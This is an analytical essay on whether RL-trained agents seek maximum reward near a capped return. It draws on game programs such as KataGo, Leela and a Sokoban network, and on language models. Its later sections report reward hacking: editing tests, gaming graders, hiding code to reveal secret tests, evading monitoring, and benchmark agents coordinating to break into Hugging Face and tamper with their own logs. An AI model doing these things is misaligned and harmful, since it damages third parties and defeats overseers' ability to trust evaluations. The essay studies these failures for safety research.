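A policy may learn a habit on hard tasks and apply it to easy ones, so we can't predict its behavior near the cap just from the weak training pressure there. When developers replace solved tasks with harder ones, the policy keeps training on tasks where success is uncertain and extra effort often improves its chances. Suppose checking an answer raises the chance of success from 50% to 70% on a hard task, but only from 99% to 99.9% on an easy one. If the policy is equally likely to check on both, one hard task pushes it towards checking as strongly as about 22 easy ones. If it has one habit for both kinds of task, the hard ones will largely determine that habit.

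Wu and colleagues found something like this in language models. They selected problems that a model solved on every attempt before training, so GRPO made no reward-driven updates from them. The model's answers to these problems still grew longer during training. On test problems, words that signal doubt or checking, such as "wait" and "however", became more common both on hard problems and on ones the model always solved, with a larger increase on the hard ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on hard problems makes the model more likely to use these words everywhere, and that each one tends to start another stretch of reasoning.

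Unnecessary checking can also become more common without hard tasks. Outcome-based training reinforces every part of a successful attempt, including checks the model makes after finding the answer. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a model with rewards only for correctness and format. As accuracy rose, the model did more checking after the correct answer first appeared.

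It is therefore hard to tell how much of the extra checking comes from hard tasks. Wu and colleagues also saw answers to solved problems grow longer when a model was trained to imitate examples, without any reward. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the choice of tasks matters. It argues that filtering out easy problems leads models to produce longer reasoning as if length made it better. When training kept moderately easy problems and gave them extra weight, models learned to solve harder ones without longer answers, even though no reward term penalized length.

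Developers can also train models to check less. *REA-RL* (2025) added a reward for shorter answers, which greatly reduced reflection on easy problems but preserved it on hard ones. Wu and colleagues cut off unusually long answers when every attempt in a group had succeeded. An answer that lost its conclusion then failed, so a group that would have given no training signal instead pushed the policy away from excess length. For one model, their full method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 43.1% while using about a fifth as much text. These results don't show that the checking was just a heuristic, because an expected-return maximizer would also stop checking once it lowered expected return.

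Harder tasks may also teach a policy to force success. If one attempt in a group of 16 passes and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that attempt has a weight of √15, or about 3.9. The method in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) amplifies such rare successes further. If an attempt passes because the policy edited the tests, the update reinforces the editing as strongly as it would an honest solution. A policy that learned to edit tests this way might later do so on a task it could almost certainly solve honestly.

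The general motive in the argument for score-seeking could arise in the same way. A policy might learn on hard tasks to do whatever improves its odds, and keep doing so on easy ones. This is the best reply to the claim that weak gradients near the cap make the certainty-seeking argument irrelevant. But policies learn from hard tasks mostly through large differences in the odds. A policy that always prefers better odds and one that ignores differences below 1% would act alike when checking raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%. Training on such tasks therefore gives little reason to expect the first policy rather than the second.

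## What game-playing agents trained on capped returns do

Games are the simplest place to observe how trained agents behave near a cap. In Go and chess, a win is worth the maximum, and winning sooner or by a larger margin earns nothing extra. But many of the strongest game programs combine a trained network with a search procedure that programmers wrote by hand, and the word "agent" tends to obscure the distinction between them.

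*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) studied KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. The main outputs of KataGo's network are a policy head, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then looks ahead, concentrating on moves that the policy head favours or that lead to positions with high value estimates. KataGo trains the network by playing against itself. The policy head learns to copy the results of the search, and the value head learns to predict the winner. AlphaZero used the same basic method.

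KataGo passes the mechanism test by construction when its search is switched on. This provides little evidence about what training does to a network, so trained policies have to be studied mainly in networks with search switched off.

### Safer wins and wasted points

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, while playing some moves that professionals would consider bad. According to Stegmaier's blog post about the match documentary, *Have You Watched “AlphaGo”?* (2019), the developers worked out that these moves gave AlphaGo a significantly higher chance of winning. Its choice of moves did not depend on the margin of victory.

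Suppose a program can attack and win by 20 points 95% of the time, or play quietly and win by half a point 97% of the time. The quiet move has the higher expected return by 0.02, because the size of a win doesn't affect the return. A program that plays it is ranking moves by their probability of success, as the certainty-seeking argument assumes.

The same programs also give away points without making the win any safer. In AlphaGo's games against itself, the winning side often let a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point in roughly the last twenty moves, and never lost a game by doing this. Leela Zero, an open-source program, also plays weaker moves when it is ahead and often wins by very little. Chess engines of the AlphaZero type can take more moves than they need to finish won games for the same reason. Checkmate in three moves and checkmate in thirty earn the same return.

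Trading points for safety is good evidence of maximization. Wasting points is harder to interpret, because a strict maximizer can choose any of the moves that are exactly tied, and late in a Go game the ties may be real. A program that ignores small differences in risk would waste points too. Still, the waste shows that training a program to win needn't make it maximize things that usually go with winning, such as territory.

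AlphaGo also played badly when it was losing. *Wishful Thinking*, by the Go software developer Anders Kierulf, describes its fourth game against Lee, which it lost. Once its chance of winning dropped, AlphaGo began making threats that Lee could easily refute and that only lost it points. This may be because estimates of the chance of winning are no more useful near zero than near one. If every move looks almost hopeless, small errors in the estimates can decide which one the program plays.

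### Plans inside a Sokoban network

AlphaGo's designers gave it a search, but a network might also learn to look ahead from reward alone. Researchers have tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking it off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for each step. The return therefore couldn't exceed 14. The training was model-free and the network had no built-in search, but it had a memory and ran its three layers three times before each move.

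Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network of the same design. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether the agent would later push a box off each square of the grid, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn on the grid, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

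A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether the plans control behaviour by altering them. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activity by adding the pattern for "never" on squares along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the agent's planned walking route, it took the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Editing the planned route of a box worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

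Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult standard levels, where their probe could predict over 90% of box movements fifty steps ahead. Editing the plan changed the next move as intended about half the time. It often failed when the new move would have trapped a box.

The researchers also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level, even though every step carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent's plan was usually worse than normal when it began to circle, and improved about 60% faster while it circled. When the researchers let the network run for six steps before the agent could move, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared.

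A two-step detour reduces the return by 0.2 and finishing the level adds 10, so the detour raises the expected return if it increases the chance of finishing by more than about two percentage points. The circling is a small version of the extra check in the certainty-seeking argument, and the network learned it without instructions. However, the network learned to circle where success was far from certain. Versions that the researchers retrained to study the circling solved only 60% to 70% of medium-difficulty levels, so a detour could easily increase the chance of finishing by several percentage points. The experiment doesn't show that the agent would take a detour that increased the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

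It is also unclear whether the network compares the outcomes of different plans. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an internal estimate of each plan's value but couldn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), partly reverse-engineered the planning. The network stores future pushes in separate channels for each direction, and learned connections extend these paths across the grid, with negative values at obstacles.

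The network represents where its moves will lead and acts on that representation. This is about half of what the mechanism test requires, and it counts against the strongest version of the view that training only produces heuristics. But the plans researchers have found are about boxes and targets. Getting boxes onto targets earns the reward in every level, so the experiments can't distinguish a network that plans for return from one that plans to solve the puzzle.

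### A chess network that finds the win and plays something else

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found look-ahead in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, with its search switched off (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). Reward reached this network only indirectly, because its developers trained it to copy the results of searches by an earlier version.

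The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move changed. They then ran the network on the original position while replacing its activity at one square with the activity from the altered position. If the network does worse, that square held information it needed. The square where the network's own second move would land was unusually important. In one layer, replacing the activity there cut the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.5 on average, enough to take a 50% probability down to 13%. Even the most important of the unrelated squares had a much smaller effect. A probe could also read the network's second move from its activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

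Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network often doesn't play the best move its look-ahead finds. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, and found 8,648 difficult puzzles where an earlier layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead was working normally. In nearly half of these puzzles, the line the network rejected ended in checkmate.

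Most of the puzzles' solutions involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers gave more weight to protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues edited its activity to make it give less weight to threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

This is a clear failure of the choice test, because in 97% of these puzzles the network's own value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network played. Comparing the two estimates would have avoided the mistake, but the policy head doesn't compare them. Bad training targets can't explain the failure, because the search used in training put 93% of its visits on the correct move when the researchers ran it on these puzzles. The positions had probably never come up in training, where solid moves are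 usually good.

With enough search, the full engine finds the solutions again. Search compares outcomes, whereas the network alone makes no such comparison, or at least doesn't reliably act on one. Puzzles are an unusually hard test because their authors look for positions where ordinary good moves fail, and the editing experiments cover only one network. Still, the network's preference for safety differs from a preference for certainty, since playing a quiet move instead of a forced checkmate looks cautious but makes winning *less* certain.

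### Go programs that are sure of winning and lose

Wang and colleagues trained adversaries to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the rules KataGo was using gave no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it. KataGo passed before removing the adversary's stray stones from its territory, and the adversary then passed and won on points.

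An agent that wanted to be certain of winning would have captured those stones before passing. Under these scoring rules, capturing them would not have lowered its score if the opponent had no better move than to pass. KataGo's network passed without capturing them. Wang and colleagues fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. According to the certainty-seeking argument, a maximizer should already have this kind of caution, but Wang and colleagues had to add it by hand.

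Their second attack also works when KataGo uses search. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 search visits per move, which is enough for superhuman play, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Amateurs can beat the adversary, but for most of a typical game KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped just one move before the capture.

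KataGo with search loses these games because its estimates are badly wrong, and it could still be ranking its moves quite strictly by those estimates. The games therefore don't show that it stops maximizing at a 99% chance of winning. They do complicate the premise that a maximizer always estimates some remaining risk that it can try to reduce. An agent can only address risks that its estimates include, and a value head can rate a nearly lost game as an almost certain win. More search helped, but the blind spot remained even with a thousand times more search than KataGo needed to beat the best humans.

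KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- **Training on ring positions.** A new adversary won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even with 65,536 visits per move.
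- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final network beat most of the earlier adversaries, but a newly trained one won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defence.
- **A different type of network.** A transformer trained from scratch had the same weakness.

People can easily learn to avoid the ring attack, and its variations look much alike to them, but the defended networks seem to have learned responses to particular versions. This fits Turner's picture of training better than the idea that a general drive to win takes over in unfamiliar positions, although a player with a perfect desire to win could also have a blind spot about rings.

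### The agent that ignored the coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved it elsewhere in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call it "goal misgeneralization" when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

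In *CoinRun* (2023), where the reward is 1 for the coin and 0 otherwise, a normally trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Even this small difference might come from the normally trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. It still collects many coins because it runs into them on the way to the right-hand wall. In one level, it reached the wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind it.

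This agent passes the score test and clearly fails the choice test. It may lack the information needed to pass the choice test, since Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that its internal state doesn't represent the coin. As in Turner's example of the red object, running right and going for the coin earned the same reward throughout training. The endless jumping also shows that excess effort doesn't require a maximizer, because the agent was repeating a habit that had worked until the level ended, and it had no signal to stop when the level didn't end.

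More varied training largely fixes the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports that placing coins at random within just the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. CoinRun therefore doesn't rule out policy gradients producing an agent that pursues what earns reward. An agent that recognized where the reward was and didn't pursue it would be much stronger evidence against the score-seeking view, but CoinRun doesn't show this.

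### How small a difference changes the move?

AlphaGo's preference for safer wins shows that a program can rank a 97% chance above a 95% chance. The certainty-seeking argument needs it to keep doing this at 99.9% and 99.99%, and here the details of the search matter. AlphaZero-type programs choose which move to explore next by a rule like

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's estimated chance of winning, P is the probability the policy head gives it, n is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the total number of visits, and c is a constant. The search visits the move with the highest score, updates Q, n and N, and repeats. At the end, the program plays the move with the most visits.

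Suppose there are two moves, and the policy head gives a probability of 0.6 to one that wins 99.9% of the time and 0.4 to one that wins 99.99% of the time. Let c be 1.5, and assume the search's estimates are exactly right. After 800 visits, the riskier move has about 477 and the safer one about 323, so the program plays the riskier move. If the moves had been equally safe, the split would have been 480 to 320, so the difference in safety shifted only three visits. The safer move would take the lead only after roughly 440,000 visits. If the riskier move won just 90% of the time, the safer one would overtake it after about thirty visits.

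Close to the cap, this kind of search mostly picks the moves the network already rated as likely, even though it compares outcomes at every step. Errors in real estimates make good moves even harder to tell apart, and training does little to correct those errors near the cap. This difficulty explains dawdling better than a rule that 99.9% is good enough, because the program has no such threshold. More computation reduces the difficulty, so a program that looks indifferent at 800 visits could become quite selective at a million. That is some reason not to treat indifference near the cap as a permanent safety feature.

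The networks on their own give less support to the certainty-seeking argument. Leela's network fails to take wins that its own value head identifies, KataGo's network passes when it could safely play on, and the CoinRun agent runs past its reward. The Sokoban network comes closest to giving something up for better odds, but only where the odds could improve a lot.

None of these agents could have taken extreme measures. A Go program can only place a stone or pass, even if it perfectly maximizes its chance of winning. The Sokoban agent can only move in four directions, and in testing it had 120 steps to finish. The agents couldn't switch off an opponent, change the score or acquire more computers, and they couldn't affect a game's result once it was over. Games therefore provide evidence about whether agents rank actions by their chance of success, but not about what agents that do so would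 try if they had more options.

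## What language models trained on outcome rewards do

Language models have many of the options that game-playing agents lack. A coding agent can read its grader's source code, edit the tests, search the internet for answers or look for a way out of the sealed-off environment it is meant to work in. So its behaviour shows what a policy trained on capped returns does when it can get a high score in ways its developers didn't intend.

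Older reward hacking looks mostly accidental. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race. Reasoning models often write out their plan to hack the reward before carrying it out. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that state their intent to subvert a task openly in their reasoning, which includes the words "Let's hack".

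*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, describes models from several developers exploiting bugs in scoring code. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, because the models showed that they knew users didn't want it and disavowed cheating when asked. In one METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", fell to 70% when it asked the model not to reward hack, and rose to 95% when it asked the model to use only methods the designer likely intended. These differences may be noise, since every figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests few attempts. But the model still hacked in at least 70% of attempts with every instruction.

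### How often models cheat

By 2026 evaluators were recording more elaborate cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. The list began with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The list gives no incident rate because it doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

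Other evaluators have measured very different rates. The first three rows below come from Rogero's survey, which draws on METR, the coding-tool company Cursor and the research group Transluce. The last two come from tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

| What the evaluators counted | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
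| Attempts to cheat on tasks in an early version of MirrorCode | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 80% |
| Successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, that retrieved a known answer | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 63% |
| Users' coding transcripts with severe overselling or evasion of monitoring | Coding agents in real use | nearly 2% |
| Bypasses of the evaluation across 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
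| Bypasses of the evaluation across 25 scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In its own announcement, Gray Swan (2026) gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the best Anthropic and OpenAI models. The table's rows aren't comparable with each other. Cursor's 63%, for instance, is a share of successes and relies on another model's judgment of whether each solution was retrieved or derived.

Frequent cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do, since the result depends on how evaluators count attempts that passed by cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. According to Rogero, METR did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's capabilities.

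These rates are weak evidence of how consistently a model picks the action with the highest expected return. To measure that, evaluators would need to know, for each attempt, whether the model knew a way to cheat and whether cheating would have improved its expected grade. A model that cheats on 60% of tasks might be missing most of its opportunities or using nearly all of them. Low rates are ambiguous too. If cheating would have raised the score in most of Gray Swan's scenarios, a model that cheated 0.8% of the time would clearly fail the choice test. But a score-seeker would also behave well if it suspected that the scenarios were really meant to catch cheating.

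Language models sometimes reason about what graders will reward. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a trap. In one, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders will reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so the examples show that such reasoning happens but not how often.

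### What outcome-based training contributes

Rogero calls it almost tautological that training reinforces successful hacks, and cites some direct evidence from the Qwen Team, which compared a coding model's training progress with and without a blocker for one kind of hack. In Kunvar Thaman's benchmark, which Rogero's survey also covers, reinforcement learning after pretraining is associated with higher rates of hacking. Other differences between the models could partly explain this association, but it is consistent with the growing influence of the grader that Højmark and colleagues saw during o3's training.

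Reward hacking can also spread to new tasks through supervised finetuning, which involves no search for reward. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes models trained on examples of hacking where the harm was minor. Their rate of successful hacking on tasks where it would cause serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the models may have learned a fairly narrow pattern. Even so, supervised finetuning can make hacking spread, so its spread after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the reward became a goal.

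The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is also hard to explain by outcome-based training alone, since leading laboratories all rely on it heavily. They may use different amounts of it, and some may have training tasks that are easier to cheat on. Rogero's survey gives some evidence that the developer matters. Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The same trend appeared on the benchmark ImpossibleBench, except for Anthropic's Claude models, while on another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models hacked less.

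Developers can reduce reward hacking by making tests harder to exploit, although a more capable model may find a new weakness. They can also tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. A model that then hacks is following its instructions, which seems to keep training from teaching it to defy them. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why this works. Penalizing a model for thinking about hacks is riskier. OpenAI found that this didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent.

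It is also hard to know whether a developer has removed the tendency or only its visible signs. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay, argues that OpenAI probably trained Astra with methods similar to those it used for Sol, which came out less than two months earlier. The author doubts that the company could have corrected Sol's reward hacking so quickly. Gray Swan's later result for a version of Astra is evidence against that view, but it isn't conclusive if the model recognizes tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

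### Cheating when honest work would probably fail

Models seem to cheat most when they are stuck. Thaman found that models that don't hack on standard tasks may start hacking again on harder versions, and METR found something similar. When Qwen's developers blocked certain ways of fetching code from the internet, agents tried other commands to get around the block.

An expected-return maximizer would show this pattern. Suppose honest work succeeds with probability p, and cheating succeeds unless someone detects it, which happens with probability d and brings a grade of 0. The expected returns are

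honest work: p

cheating: 1 − d.

Cheating is better when p, the chance of succeeding honestly, is less than 1 − d, the chance of cheating undetected. If the chance of detection is 20%, a maximizer cheats on every task where its chance of succeeding honestly is below 80% and works honestly on the rest. Someone who uses it only for easy tasks would never see it cheat.

A simple heuristic could produce the same pattern. Training might reinforce "after several failed attempts, look for a shortcut", because that is when shortcuts raised the reward from 0 to 1. To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary the chance of detection and the chance of solving the task honestly. If the chance of detection falls from 20% to 0.1%, a maximizer should also start cheating on tasks it could solve honestly 99% of the time, while a policy that looks for shortcuts only when stuck would still try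 to solve them honestly.

The certainty-seeking argument is about agents that are *nearly sure* of success, but more cheating on hard tasks shows only that a policy will make some effort to succeed when it would otherwise probably fail.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most extreme known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

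METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the test programs can't be broken through the specified weakness. This unintentionally gave many agents a task they couldn't do honestly. The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks, and their search led them to each other.

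Within hours of setting up a shared message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. As METR understands it, submitting that flag would have earned a passing score. But the instructions said that using any weakness other than the intended one would count as failure, and the agents concluded from the paper describing the benchmark that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had found the flag. OpenAI hadn't set up that check. Because the agents believed the flag would be rejected, they spent days looking for ways to make it seem that they had found it honestly.

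The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's initial account, in which the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR's investigators later concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key was of little use. They hoped records of other runs would show how to get a dishonest answer accepted.

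### What the agents were trying to get

Much of the agents' behaviour fits score-seeking. They planned over several days, split up the work and chose subgoals because these might help with the score, such as getting into another company's computers. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. A collection of narrow habits seems unlikely to produce all this without some planning towards an outcome.

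But some of the behavior doesn't fit an agent that cares only about its own score. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to give other agents useful information. Organizers on the message board looked for agents that had little budget left or whose transcripts already contained the forbidden flag, and pointed out that these agents had no score to lose. That made the sacrifice smaller, but an agent that cares only about its score would still have no reason to help. METR found that agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which could explain this.

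The agents also paid close attention to what the scorer would see in the record of their actions, but hardly any to what it would see in their written reasoning, where many of them discussed cheating openly. This looks more like a habit from training than a calculation, since a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. METR isn't sure why this happened. One of its suggestions is that OpenAI tries not to train on models' reasoning, so the agents may have learned not to consider who might read it.

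Not every agent joined in. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part, but a reader commenting on the online copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, asked for the name of one that had refused after judging the activity malicious. A much larger group of agents never found the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, and 30% of them had impossible tasks, then about 6,000 agents had impossible tasks and most of those never used the board. Some may have tried and failed to find it. Others may have given up honestly, but METR's data can't show this because it includes only agents that used the board.

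The claim that the agents were seeking a score is an inference, although a well-supported one. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and no access to the main model. They relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and found that the copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. They also could not rule out that Sol, which had taken part in the incident, misled them. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose during training.

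The case also doesn't meet the conditions that Turner said would prove him wrong. Trying to deceive a scorer resembles one of them, but another requires a clear choice between getting more reward and completing the task. Many of these agents had no such choice, because their task couldn't be completed.

### Long odds and last doubts

The agents thought they were going to fail when they broke in, even though they already had the answer. Bostrom's paperclip counter also takes extreme measures after it has succeeded, but it is almost sure of its success and acts on a tiny remaining doubt.

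Suppose an agent gives itself no chance of passing and thinks of a drastic plan that would work 2% of the time. Trying the plan raises its expected return from 0 to 0.02, and it loses nothing if the plan fails, because it expected a grade of 0 anyway. For an agent with a 99.9% chance of passing, trying the same plan would lower its expected return from 0.999 to 0.02.

A policy therefore doesn't have to be a strict maximizer to take extreme measures when its odds are poor. A policy that ignores any difference smaller than one percentage point would still try the 2% plan, and so would one that had learned never to give up. Most of the agents in METR's data were far from certain to succeed, so the break-in is very little evidence about the certainty-seeking argument.

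It does raise a different problem for using a cap to limit an agent's effort. The agents could have collected their maximum return at once, but a false belief about the scorer kept them working. A cap can only hold an agent back if the agent thinks it has reached the cap or is close to it. Under all-or-nothing grading, an agent that wrongly believes it has failed has, by its own estimate, as much left to gain as one that really has failed.

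Some agents also took steps that they didn't expect to work. One group had exposed themselves to the forbidden flag and tried deleting local records of it, while acknowledging that the scorer probably kept its own copy. They were trying to improve their odds slightly, which is closer to what the argument describes. But deleting the records took almost no effort, and the agents were already almost certain to fail, so even an unlikely improvement could seem worth having.

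### Whether models act differently when they expect a grade

In August 2026, researchers argued online about why models that cheat so much in tests can seem well behaved in daily use. One side cited GPT-5.6 Sol, which a person could use regularly and hardly ever see cheat. This side argued that training produces two separate kinds of behavior. In ordinary use, models show reflexes, such as a peculiar writing style or a tendency to overstate their success. These reflexes persist even after a user explains that they are unwelcome, so they don't look like means to an end. Models pursue a score flexibly only in situations that resemble a graded exercise.

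A model can pick up reflexes of this sort. OpenAI once trained a model with a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, but the reward also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. According to Rogero, OpenAI then trained new models on the resulting outputs, and several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. A model that was adapting to each user or grader would have stopped mentioning them when doing so no longer brought reward.

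Critics replied that models do cheat in ordinary coding work, and that personal experience is a poor guide to how often. *Your AIs don't do what you want* reports a collection of more than three thousand cases of reward hacking outside tests. Those cases can't be used to calculate a rate, but Transluce found severe misbehaviour in nearly 2% of users' coding transcripts. That is a high rate for something so serious, though low enough that many users might not notice it.

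The critics also offered other explanations for the contrast. Tests tend to be long and unsupervised, whereas a user often checks in every few minutes and corrects mistakes. Tests are also harder on average, and a model that cheats only as a last resort will rarely cheat on routine work. Some of the good behaviour in ordinary use may also come from reinforcement learning, with graders so complicated that being helpful is the easiest way to satisfy them. A model could then be seeking a high score all the time and behave differently only because the graders differ.

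Those who emphasized reflexes accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants in some situations, and their critics accepted that this may depend on context. They still disagree about whether a belief about grading causes the difference in behavior, or whether task length, difficulty and lack of supervision do.

Anthropic found that a model which had learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. This difference between settings doesn't show that the model was tracking whether anyone was grading it, since complex tasks differ from chats in many other ways.

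Researchers could test the possible causes separately by giving a model four versions of the same programming problem, in which the session is either short or long and the task looks like either a benchmark or a real customer's project. If cheating rises with session length but not when the task looks like a benchmark, a belief about grading is probably not the cause. The versions would need to be equally difficult and offer equally obvious opportunities to cheat, and the test would fail if the model recognized that the customer's project wasn't real.

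For capped returns, the dispute affects where the certainty-seeking argument could apply. A policy that seeks a high score only in what look like graded exercises might pass the choice test only there, and its extreme measures would then be confined to those situations. The Hugging Face attack shows that this limit isn't reassuring, because what a policy does in an exercise can affect the real world.

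### Offering the score without the task

The simplest way to test whether a model pursues a high grade is to make the grade and the task require different actions. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from o3's training run in which a user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data shows that the grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint considered the conflict and gave the answer the grader rewarded. In another case, a model found a hidden grading script that searched for a certain pattern of code, and added the pattern to a program that had no use for it.

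The researchers picked these examples by hand too, but they also report rates for their tests of this kind. Two checkpoints from the run took an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, and reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32%. The grade affected what these models did, but not reliably. A strict maximizer that understood the situation would have taken such an action nearly every time. In some of the remaining transcripts, the model may have missed the clue or suspected a trap.

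This is why the researchers changed a model's beliefs with invented documents instead of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt. They first tested the method on three copies of a language model, training one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. On the three other sets of tasks, it was less reliable for the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader.

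They then applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. If the models had learned only to edit tests, changing the grader's preferred coding style should have made little difference. For the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, swapping the preferred style changed how often the model used that style by 86 percentage points on average, up from 33 before the training. For Kimi K2.5, the change rose only from 2 points to 15.

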